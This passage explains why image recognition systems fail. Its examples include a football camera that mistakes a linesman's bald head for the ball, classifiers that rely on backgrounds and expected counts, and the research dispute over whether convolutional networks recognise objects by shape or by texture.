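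The last step is to place the rectangle. The patent suggests a main view of about a third of the pitch, centred either on the ball or on the average position of the players. The system first smooths the ball's path so that the picture doesn't jump with every detection.

Smoothing hides short errors. Suppose the view covers 35 metres of the pitch's length, and the software centres it on the average of the detections from the last few seconds. The head is 40 metres along the pitch from the ball. If a quarter of the detections are of the head, the view shifts by 10 metres and the ball stays in it, since the edge is 17.5 metres from the centre. Once the head's share passes about 44%, the ball leaves the picture and returns only when enough correct detections have accumulated. A viewer can therefore get the impression that the software makes fewer or more errors than it does.

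### Using the players

Detectors find people much more easily than the ball. In *A Computer Vision Framework for Multi-Class Detection and Tracking*, Tshiani (2026) trained one detector to find players, goalkeepers, referees and the ball in broadcast footage. It found 97.8% of the players and 92.5% of the referees, but only 51.1% of the balls.

In the projection example, detecting the linesman as a person would solve the problem. Because his feet are on the ground, the software would correctly place him outside the pitch, and it could then reject any "ball" at the top of a person standing there. The exception is a throw-in, when a player stands on or behind the touchline with the real ball above his head. The software therefore also has to tell officials from players, and Oz includes the referee and people waiting on the sidelines among those it should recognise.

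Players' positions are also evidence of where the ball is likely to be. Vorobev and colleagues let their program assume that a player has the ball, that it is in free flight, that someone has just kicked it out of sight, or that it has left the pitch. When the ball disappears into a group of players, the program can assume it is still there instead of searching the whole picture for something round.

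Pixellot's competitor Veo goes further in its patent, *A computer-implemented method for automated detection of a moving area of interest* (Taxbøl, Teisbæk and Reinicke, 2025), which describes a model trained on pictures of players for which the ball's position is known. The model estimates the direction of the ball from each player's posture, and the software combines these estimates. If most of the players are facing a point 40 metres from the linesman, his head becomes an unlikely candidate for the ball even if it has a high score of its own. The patent reports no test of how often this would prevent an error.

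### Harder training examples

None of these checks changes the detector's scores, but training could lower the score it gives the linesman's head. Almost every location in a frame is background, and most of it is easy to recognise. Komorowski and colleagues therefore trained on at most three background locations for each ball location, choosing those with the highest loss, a method known as hard negative mining.

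A patch of grass that scores 0.01 for "ball" has a loss of about 0.01, while a head that scores 0.55 has a loss of 0.80, so the method selects the head and training lowers its score. This only works if the training footage contains such heads. Komorowski and colleagues used matches from the Italian league, which could not show how the detector would score a bald linesman's head in low Scottish sunlight.

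Video can supply hard examples without anyone labelling them. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) collected cases in which a face detector "flickered", briefly reporting a face that it did not report in the neighbouring frames. Of 511 cases the researchers checked, 453 were mistakes, 16 were real faces and the rest were ambiguous. A company that records thousands of matches a month could gather examples this way at little cost. But a ball detector that mistakes a head for the ball in frame after frame doesn't flicker, so the method would tend to miss the most damaging errors.

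Pixellot may have retrained its model after the match, or it may have added a rule for the touchline. Training on new examples of one linesman's head wouldn't necessarily stop the model from mistaking another's for the ball. The classifier that Alcorn and colleagues trained on unusual poses learned to recognise particular buses and cabs but still failed on others.

Tshiani reports that a football detector still sometimes mistakes boots or bald heads for the ball. The detector's precision for the ball was 0.914, meaning that about 91% of the balls it reported were real, and its recall was 0.511, meaning that it found about 51% of the real balls. The test images contained only 45 balls, so the detector found about 23 and made roughly two false reports, far too few to estimate how often a bald head causes one. Tshiani also used a small model because of limited hardware, so the result is weak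 evidence about the best current systems.

### Extra viewpoints and a sensor in the ball

Better hardware could remove the uncertainty about distance. Two cameras in different parts of the stadium have different lines of sight to the linesman's head, and the lines cross where the head is, 1.8 metres above the ground and outside the pitch. The three cameras at Inverness couldn't do this well because they were side by side in one unit. Vorobev and colleagues used four cameras around the stadium to measure the ball's true position for their test, with an average error of less than 10 centimetres. They estimate that multi-camera systems cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per stadium.

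A sensor inside the ball would address the confusion most directly, because only the ball would have one. FIFA (2025) combines such a sensor with multiple cameras to alert officials to offsides. If the sensor reports the ball's position, a camera system can ignore round objects elsewhere. If it reports only movement or contact, the system still has to find the ball in the images, but it can reject objects whose movements don't match. Either way, every match ball needs a working sensor and the ground needs equipment to receive its signal, which is a lot to ask of a league that chose unmanned cameras to show its matches for £10.

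## When the surroundings decide what the object is

In March 2018, a year before the duck-rabbit test, Janelle Shane described how Microsoft Azure's image-recognition service reported sheep in photographs of green hillsides. She zoomed in on one photograph and checked every speck but found no sheep, and the service made the same mistake with every landscape of this type. *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (Nautilus, 2018) explains that the service also mislabelled real sheep in unusual places. It labelled them as cats when they were indoors and as dogs when they were on a leash or in someone's arms. It labelled goats in trees as birds, or possibly giraffes.

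Shane collected funny mistakes, many of them from a second program called NeuralTalk2, and did not count how often either program was right, so the examples can't show how common such errors were. But they suggest that a label can depend on where an animal is as well as on what it looks like. Other researchers have since tested this under controlled conditions.

### Context as evidence

Context is everything in the scene other than the object to be recognised, along with the object's position. For example, a football camera uses context when it ignores round objects outside the pitch. Relying on context is not in itself a mistake. Some animals are more common in some places than others, so the background is evidence about which animal a picture shows.

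Bayes' rule gives the weight this evidence deserves. Suppose a photograph shows a blurred brown shape *s* on a background *b*, and the animal is either a cow or a horse. In odds form, the rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid s,b)}{P(\text{horse}\mid s,b)} = \frac{P(\text{cow}\mid b)}{P(\text{horse}\mid b)} \times \frac{P(s\mid \text{cow})}{P(s\mid \text{horse})}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds that the animal is a cow rather than a horse, given only the background. The second is how many times more often cows produce such a shape than horses do. The formula assumes that an animal looks the same wherever it stands.

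Suppose a collection of images has equal numbers of cows and horses, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the horses on a beach. Suppose also that cows produce this brown shape three times as often as horses do.

| Background | Odds from the background (cow : horse) | Odds from the shape | Combined odds | Chance of a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 9 : 1 | 3 : 1 | 27 : 1 | 96% |
| Beach | 1 : 9 | 3 : 1 | 1 : 3 | 25% |

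The best answer for a blurry brown shape is "cow" on grass and "horse" on a beach. If horses were nine times as common as cows in beach photographs, but the picture were sharp enough for the shape to favour a cow by 99 to 1, the odds of a cow would be 11 to 1, or about 92%. Context should therefore decide the answer only when the object is hard to make out.

A classifier can do this multiplication by adding to a raw score. When softmax converts the raw scores of two labels into probabilities, the odds are the exponential of the difference between the scores. A feature that responds to grass can therefore multiply the odds of "cow" by 9 if it adds about 2.2 to the cow score.

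This can go wrong in two ways. The first is that the association changes. On a seaside farm where nine out of ten animals on the beach are cows, the correct odds for the blurred shape would be 27 to 1 in favour of a cow, but a classifier trained on the original collection would still give a cow only a 25% chance, which was correct for that collection. The background has become a shortcut feature, because it predicted the label in training but doesn't here.

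The other is that the classifier gives context more weight than even the training data justify, and the empty fields look like an example. Suppose nine out of ten training photographs of green hillsides contained sheep. If a clear photograph with no visible sheep is 1,000 times more likely when no sheep are there, the odds of sheep fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 1,000, or less than 1%. A high base rate alone would therefore not justify the tag. The network must have given too little weight to the absence of visible sheep, unless it mistook a rock for a sheep.

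### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial service, gave to images of cows. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence score of 0.99. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and its closest label for another beach scene was "mammal".

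Their main experiment used camera traps, cameras that biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when something warm or moving passes. The cameras stay in one place, so the background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 kinds of animal at ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and at nine new sites.

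| Input to the classifier | Error at known sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The classifier could have used the background at known sites because each site has its own mix of species. Recognising a particular group of rocks narrows down which animal is likely to be there, but doesn't help at a new site. Cropping the pictures reduced the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. Even then, the classifier made more than twice as many errors at new sites, so the scenery can't be the whole explanation. The crops still contained some background, and the sites also differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle.

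To separate the background from these other differences, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the objects into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. Cutting and pasting can itself cause errors, so they compared edited pictures whose new background came from a picture of the same class with edited pictures whose new background came from a picture of a random class.

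A standard network, ResNet-50, trained on these nine classes labelled 96.3% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 89.9% with a new background from the same class and 75.6% with a random one. Of the 20.7 points lost between the originals and the random backgrounds, only the 14.3-point gap between same-class and random backgrounds comes from the background's connection to the label. This gap ranged from 6 to 22 points across all the networks tested. It was smaller for those trained on the full ImageNet collection, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

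Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the object removed, reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain plenty of information that networks can learn to use.

For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers also found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class. This is a worst case, like the most damaging of 775 rotations in the experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, so it is a poor guide to typical photographs. The same researchers describe about 35% of pictures as requiring their background, because the classifier labelled the original correctly but got the object wrong on a random background. But some of those random backgrounds may have misled the classifier, and it might have recognised the object with no background at all.

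### An elephant in the living room

Changing one object can also affect the labels of others. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. In some pictures it no longer detected a cup or a book that it had detected before, and in another it changed a chair's label to couch.

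The researchers then moved pasted objects through 29 pictures in steps of 5 pixels. They counted a position as affected if the detector's boxes for the original objects no longer matched those from the unedited picture well enough. With a fairly loose standard for a match, 20.6% of positions were affected. The figure fell to 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original ones. Most of the disruption therefore came from covering the original objects, but some occurred without any overlap.

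Context is only one possible reason for the rest. Pasting creates abrupt edges that real photographs lack. Detectors also usually propose several overlapping boxes and delete all but the most confident. If a pasted object causes one box to be deleted, another that the deleted one had suppressed can reappear, and the effects can spread across the picture.

A smaller test gives more direct evidence that the surroundings matter. A detector labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the box around the cat didn't correct the label, but blacking out the non-cat pixels inside it as well changed the label to "cat". When the researchers then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". The cat's own pixels never changed. This is a single picture, but it shows that pixels both near an object and farther away can affect its label.

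*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) left the object in place and added noise only to a background region, so pasted edges can't explain its results. For one set of loggerhead turtle pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1%, and a vision transformer's fell by 31 points. The study presents these pictures as examples of background features, so they are not typical of ImageNet as a whole.

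### Shortcut learning

By 2020 researchers had found many failures of this kind. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of one problem, which they called shortcut learning. Training strengthens any feature that lowers the loss, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) adds that networks tend to learn the easier features when those are enough to get the labels right. For example, a large patch of green is probably easier to learn than the shape of a sheep seen from every side.

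The problem appears only when the test breaks the association between object and background, as the new camera-trap sites and swapped backgrounds did. Held-out images from the same source don't reveal it, as with the roadside detector described earlier.

Geirhos and colleagues point to similar problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems. For example, a student who memorises the answers to past papers can do well in an exam that repeats the questions. The account unifies many findings, but it doesn't predict which shortcut a given network will learn, so researchers still have to test for each one.

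### Do newer models still depend on the background?

CLIP, the contrastive model introduced earlier, learned from far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and more varied ones. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether this had stopped it from relying on backgrounds. Their test, CounterAnimal, uses unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal, sorted by background. One version of CLIP correctly labelled 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

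These figures exaggerate the typical effect, because the researchers used this same model to choose the photographs, keeping animals and backgrounds for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points. Its accuracy dropped by 30 points on average. Other versions of CLIP, which played no part in the selection, lost 9 to 24 points. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly lost less than CLIP models of similar design, but choosing photographs for CLIP's failures biases this comparison too.

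The photographs may differ in more than their backgrounds. A vulture spreads its wings in the sky but usually folds them in a tree, which breaks the assumption that an animal looks the same everywhere. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) removed the backgrounds from CounterAnimal and found that two CLIP models still had accuracy gaps of about 10 and 6 points, nearly the same as before. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) also argues that a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a model relies on the background. For those two CLIP models, CounterAnimal seems mainly to measure how hard the animals are to recognise.

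*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) gives clearer evidence that the background can outweigh the animal when CLIP classifies an image. When the only options were "crab" and "spider", CLIP correctly labelled 42% of spiders on a beach, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), the most systematic recent test, Bersch, Tran and Roig measured how unsuitable a background was for an object. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled the gaps and pasted in other objects. They then ranked each combination by the distance between the pasted object's class and the class of the object it replaced, calculated from the weights of ten trained classifiers. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew in all 35 models they tested, dropping 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant combinations.

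The trend held after the researchers allowed for the size and position of the pasted object, but it depended on how they measured distance. Measures based on language or a dictionary's hierarchy gave different curves. Natural scenes tended to interfere with unrelated objects, but some backgrounds had the opposite effect, and accuracy rose with distance more often in human surroundings. This may be because almost anything can turn up in a kitchen, so a kitchen rules out fewer objects than a coral reef does.

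With the object removed from the picture, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time, from a list of 1,000 labels. Part of this accuracy could come from how Bersch and colleagues filled the gaps. They used a neural network, although people supervised the results. Xiao and colleagues had avoided doing so because a network might learn to fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

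They also examined the inner workings of one vision transformer. In some of its errors, many individual image patches indicated the correct object, but the final prediction was wrong. A method that gave more weight to this local evidence raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method. As with the duck-rabbit in LLaVA, the network had information that did not determine its answer.

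Models that answer in words can make both of the errors Shane described. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked such models whether a given object was present. They had GPT-4 list things that often appear with the object, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and used a detector to find photographs with and without these cues. The table gives results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

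| Model | Finds the object, cue present | Finds the object, cue absent | Reports a missing object, cue present | Reports a missing object, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

The last two columns correspond to the sheep in the empty fields. The researchers reported the cue with the largest effect for each object, which makes the differences look somewhat bigger than they would for a cue chosen in advance. But a comparison with a random baseline indicated that chance alone doesn't explain the differences. Qwen3.5, released in 2026, makes fewer of these false reports than the older models, but they are still more than 20 times as common when the usual surroundings are present.

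### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

What an object usually looks like can also influence a model's output. In July 2023 a giraffe without spots was born at a zoo in Tennessee. Shane reported on the blog AI Weirdness that an image-recognition program described the giraffe at length without mentioning that it had no spots. The omission is weak evidence, since a description can't mention everything.

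Counting errors are less open to dispute. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues used image generators to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal, and altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their accuracy on the altered pictures averaged 17%, and only 2% for the animals' legs. About 76% of all answers matched what the picture would normally have shown, such as three stripes on an Adidas shoe that had four.

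A simple classifier that used only the output of the models' image encoders was 95% accurate at counting the legs, so failure to detect them was not the main problem. Removing the background raised the models' overall accuracy from 17% to 38%, which suggests that familiar surroundings strengthened the expectation. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so at least some of the pictures were hard for them too.

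*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used an easier test of 554 pairs of pictures, mostly involving small numbers of clearly visible parts. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. Majority votes among 25 people scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though one person alone would probably make more mistakes. Of the models' wrong answers about altered pictures, 77% gave the usual number. The models were especially likely to fail to notice that a part was missing, such as an animal's fourth leg.

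In Bayesian terms, the expectation of four legs is reasonable and very strong. Someone who saw five legs in a blurred photograph should suspect a second dog. But the legs in these pictures were clear enough for people to count them almost perfectly, so the evidence should have outweighed the expectation.

Discounting such odd pictures might have been reasonable if the models had no warning of them. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore told the models that some images had been altered and that they should count only what was there. Average accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 4.3 points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted had the same effect. Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models' expectations came mainly from recognising the picture. With the duck-rabbit, by contrast, spelling cues swayed LLaVA's answers.

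The main results are for models with reasoning switched off. Turning it on in four open models raised their accuracy by 3.8 points, but the researchers did not test it on either commercial model, so the effect there could be larger.

### The objection that people use context too

People also rely on context, so it would be odd to call this a defect only in machines. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. In the beach example, a viewer who ignored the background would be wrong about the blurred brown shape more often.

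Using context is not a fault in itself, as the objection shows, but not every use of it is justified. People answered almost perfectly on the altered pictures in CounterCount, which shows that they can set aside a strong expectation when the evidence is clear. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that people can also recognise objects that are out of context, though it takes them longer. The models in these tests were misled by context or expectation even when the object was plainly visible.

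The comparison with people is less secure for backgrounds than for counting. Xiao and colleagues thought their classifiers relied on backgrounds more than people do, but they inferred this from people's ability to recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures and didn't measure how much a misleading background affects human accuracy. People who saw the pasted objects for only 40 milliseconds might make some of the same errors as the classifiers.

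### Varied backgrounds and rebalanced data

One remedy is to break the association in the training data. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Compared with one trained on the original pictures, it was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds and 22.3 points more accurate when every background came from a wrong class, but it was less accurate on ordinary pictures.

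The example of the cows and horses shows why this loss occurs. A blurred shape indicates the right animal 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1, while the background gives odds of 9 to 1. The best classifier for the original collection therefore relies on the background whenever the two disagree. If training includes equal numbers of cows and horses on each background, the background no longer predicts the label and the classifier has to rely on the shape.

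| Animals on their usual background in use | Accuracy following the background | Accuracy following the shape |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% |

Rebalancing lowers accuracy by 15 points if the backgrounds stay the same, and raises it once fewer than 75% of the animals are on their usual background. In sharp pictures, the shape is right 99% of the time and is stronger evidence than the background. A classifier that weighed both correctly would follow the shape even without rebalancing, so rebalancing would not lower its accuracy. The loss therefore occurs in pictures where the object is hard to make out, and a developer needs to know how common those will be.

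Developers can also reweight a collection to balance it, as they do for covariate shift. With 900 cows on grass and 100 on beaches, each beach cow would count nine times. But the classifier is still trained on only 100 different beach cows and may memorise them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which studies representations that ignore the background, tests the extreme case in which the rare combinations are missing. Its training photographs show two similar birds, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, each on only one kind of background, and its test includes photographs with the backgrounds swapped.

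More pictures help only if they add variety. When Beery and colleagues trained on all their pictures from each site instead of a quarter of them, accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites rose only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Going from two training sites to ten also made little difference, though they expected many more sites to help.

Another option is to locate the object first and classify only that part of the picture. In the camera-trap study, a detector's average precision fell from about 77% at known sites to 71% at new ones, a much smaller loss than the classifier's. Cropping cut the classification error by more than half at both known and new sites. But cropping removes the surroundings even when the animal is too blurred to identify without them.

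Changing the instructions is easier, but unreliable. Hosseini and colleagues told three models to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading background cues. All three then became more likely to report objects that were not in the image when the usual cue was present, with LLaVA's rate rising from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking for a general description first lowered LLaVA's rate to 5.6%, but the model then found only 72% of real objects in unusual surroundings, down from 85%.

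Some improvements avoid this trade-off. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP models of the same design trained on different collections. The model trained on LAION-2B, a large collection from the web, labelled 82.2% of animals correctly on common backgrounds and 66.3% on unusual ones. The model trained on the more carefully filtered DataComp-1B labelled 89.3% and 79.9% correctly. Larger models also tended to lose less accuracy on unusual backgrounds, but more training data alone did not reliably help.

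## Shape, texture and the dispute over which of them networks use

Cropping a picture to the animal removes most of the background, but a classifier can still use several features of the animal itself. In an ordinary photograph, a cat's outline, fur and colours all fit the same label, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the classifier used.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues separated shape from texture by making pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They concluded that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely on shape. This became one of the best-known claims about image classifiers, and researchers were still disputing it in 2026.

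### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues define shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline, such as the edge of an ear in front of the head. A texture is a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so one part looks much like another. Elephant skin is a texture, and so is a photograph filled with bottles, although a single bottle has a shape. Colour is the information that disappears when a picture is converted to greyscale.

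A cue-conflict image is a test image in which two features point to different labels. To make one, the researchers used style transfer, a method that combines two pictures with the help of a trained network. Each filter in the network produces a map of values across the picture. The maps record where things are, so a new picture with similar maps to a cat photograph will have similar contours. To describe the elephant skin, the method ignores position and computes a sum for every pair of filters:

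$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Here *F*ᵢₖ is the value of filter *i* at position *k*. The sum is large if two filters tend to respond strongly in the same places, wherever those places are. The program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the picture's maps resemble the cat's and its sums resemble the elephant skin's.

ResNet-50 labelled the cat photograph "tabby cat" with a confidence score of 0.71 and the elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 0.81. Its top three labels for the combined picture were "Indian elephant" (0.64), "indri" (a kind of lemur) and "black swan", the same three in the same order as for the skin alone.

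### What people and networks chose

The full test used 16 categories, including bear, bicycle, clock and oven. Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, all of which four ImageNet networks labelled correctly. They combined the objects' shapes with the textures to make 1,280 pictures, and in 1,200 of these the shape and texture came from different categories. Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

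The usual measure, shape bias, is the share of answers that match the shape, counting only those that match either the shape or the texture.

| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The researchers then tested whether different training would change the networks' choices. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The surface of a repainted lemur no longer helps to identify it, but its contours mostly remain. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time instead of 22%. Its architecture was the same, so using convolutions does not make a preference for texture unavoidable. Texture may have been a shortcut that the network learned from ordinary photographs.

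Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers used a network that can combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small for most outlines. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correct label was among its top five 70% of the time. When they trained and tested it on the repainted pictures, this fell to 10%, compared with 79% for ResNet-50 on the same task. Small patterns are therefore enough to label many ordinary photographs, though a network that can use larger shapes may still use them.

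ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2% when it was trained only on repainted pictures. Training it on both kinds and then again on ordinary photographs brought accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the original figure.

### From a choice to a claim about reliance

The argument that networks rely on texture has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When shape and texture pointed to different labels, the networks usually chose the texture's label.
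2. The feature that decides the label in a conflict is the one that a network relies on to recognise ordinary pictures.
3. The networks therefore rely mainly on texture to recognise ordinary pictures.

The experiment tested the first premise but only assumed the second, which can be false. Suppose that in a photograph of a cat, shape adds 5 to the score for "cat", texture adds 3, and the best wrong label scores 4. Without the texture, "cat" still wins by 5 to 4, but without the shape it loses by 3 to 4, so the network relies more on shape. Now suppose that style transfer distorts the cat's contours, so they add only 3, and spreads elephant skin over the whole picture, which adds 5 to "elephant". The network will label this picture "elephant", even though it relies more on shape to recognise ordinary cats.

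The real test pictures have similar problems. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object and brings colours and pieces of contour with it. They also note that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

The background affects how strongly networks prefer shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually replaced the texture around the objects with white, and every model's preference for shape rose. Several models reached 70–80%, and one version of ResNet-50 nearly 100%. These percentages come from comparing a picture with one that shares its shape and another that shares its texture, so they are not directly comparable with the table above. But Geirhos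 and colleagues also found a weaker preference for texture when they confined the texture to the object's silhouette.

Many of the pictures are also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures in such images. Their agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so most of their answers matched neither. The usual shape-bias score does not show this, because a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% scores the same as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

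### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues tested reliance on each feature more directly by weakening one at a time in 800 ordinary photographs of objects from 16 categories and measuring how much accuracy fell. To disrupt global shape, the overall arrangement of an object, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

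Twenty people saw the same photographs for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names instead of icons. The table shows how much accuracy people and some of the networks kept, as a percentage of their accuracy on the original photographs.

| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
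| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Breaking up the local shapes in images reduced ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing the textures did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Better training reduced the dependence on local shape without a change of architecture. In a separate test on ImageNet, recognition depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the 1,000 classes. Recognition of some classes, including zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, depended unusually little on local shape.

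The size of the drop depends on how the researchers scored answers. They counted an answer as correct only if the network's confidence score exceeded 0.5. When they accepted a correct top label at any confidence, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape, instead of 28%. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 recognised them with high confidence, so the results may differ for harder pictures.

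Burgert and colleagues disagree with Geirhos and colleagues partly because the two groups define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a photograph of many bottles as a texture, even though it contains each bottle's contours. Burgert and colleagues count part-level contours as local shape and reserve "texture" for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. A network that recognises short curves wherever they occur could therefore count as texture-based in one study and shape-based in the other.

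Neither study found that the basic ResNet-50 depends much on global shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, had reached a similar conclusion with other pictures. The network they tested could not classify outline drawings, but it recognised some silhouettes, apparently from local contours. But people also kept nearly all their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues disrupted global shape. This shows only that the parts were enough to recognise these objects, not that people are unable to use global shape.

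### Whether the changes were equally damaging

Cutting a picture into 36 pieces and shuffling them may destroy more information than smoothing the picture. If so, a larger loss of accuracy after shuffling doesn't show that a network relies more on shape than on texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* and propose a way to compare the damage each change does.

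They describe each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed features and measure how well these separate the 16 categories. Their measure *J* is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a change is

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

If *J* falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each by various amounts, then compared accuracy at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

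The objection is sound, but the new experiment also replaced shuffling with warping, which leaves no seams between pieces, and this may explain much of the reversal. Four of the five networks already did worse on the blurred pictures than on the warped ones when each change had one fixed setting, before any matching for damage. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping.

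Blurring weakens contours as well as surface detail. One of Jiang and colleagues' measures of how much shape survived fell to 0.57 of its original value after blurring, whereas the filter Burgert and colleagues mostly used kept it at about 0.86. A network that depends on local contours would therefore also do badly on blurred pictures. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't isolate shape and texture perfectly and that their conclusion depends on the changes, networks and features they chose.

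### Measuring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues avoid putting shape and texture in conflict by making separate pictures of shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and of textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each picture's score is one divided by the correct label's position in the network's ranking of all 1,000 labels. If the correct label ranks first, second and fourth for three pictures, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the average is 0.58. A network can score high for both shapes and textures, or for neither.

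On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the original cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues chose ten categories that people and models could recognise clearly from shape alone, and ten that they could recognise clearly from texture alone. A score near one half therefore means that the network recognised these particular shapes and textures about equally well. It doesn't show how much the network uses each when it labels a photograph of a cat.

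The measured preference also varies between sets of cue-conflict images. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Girija (2026) reports a texture bias of 55% for a baseline ResNet-50, compared with the 78% that Geirhos and colleagues found. Girija treats texture bias as an established flaw, though other researchers dispute this, and reduces it to 30% by penalising the network for extracting local texture.

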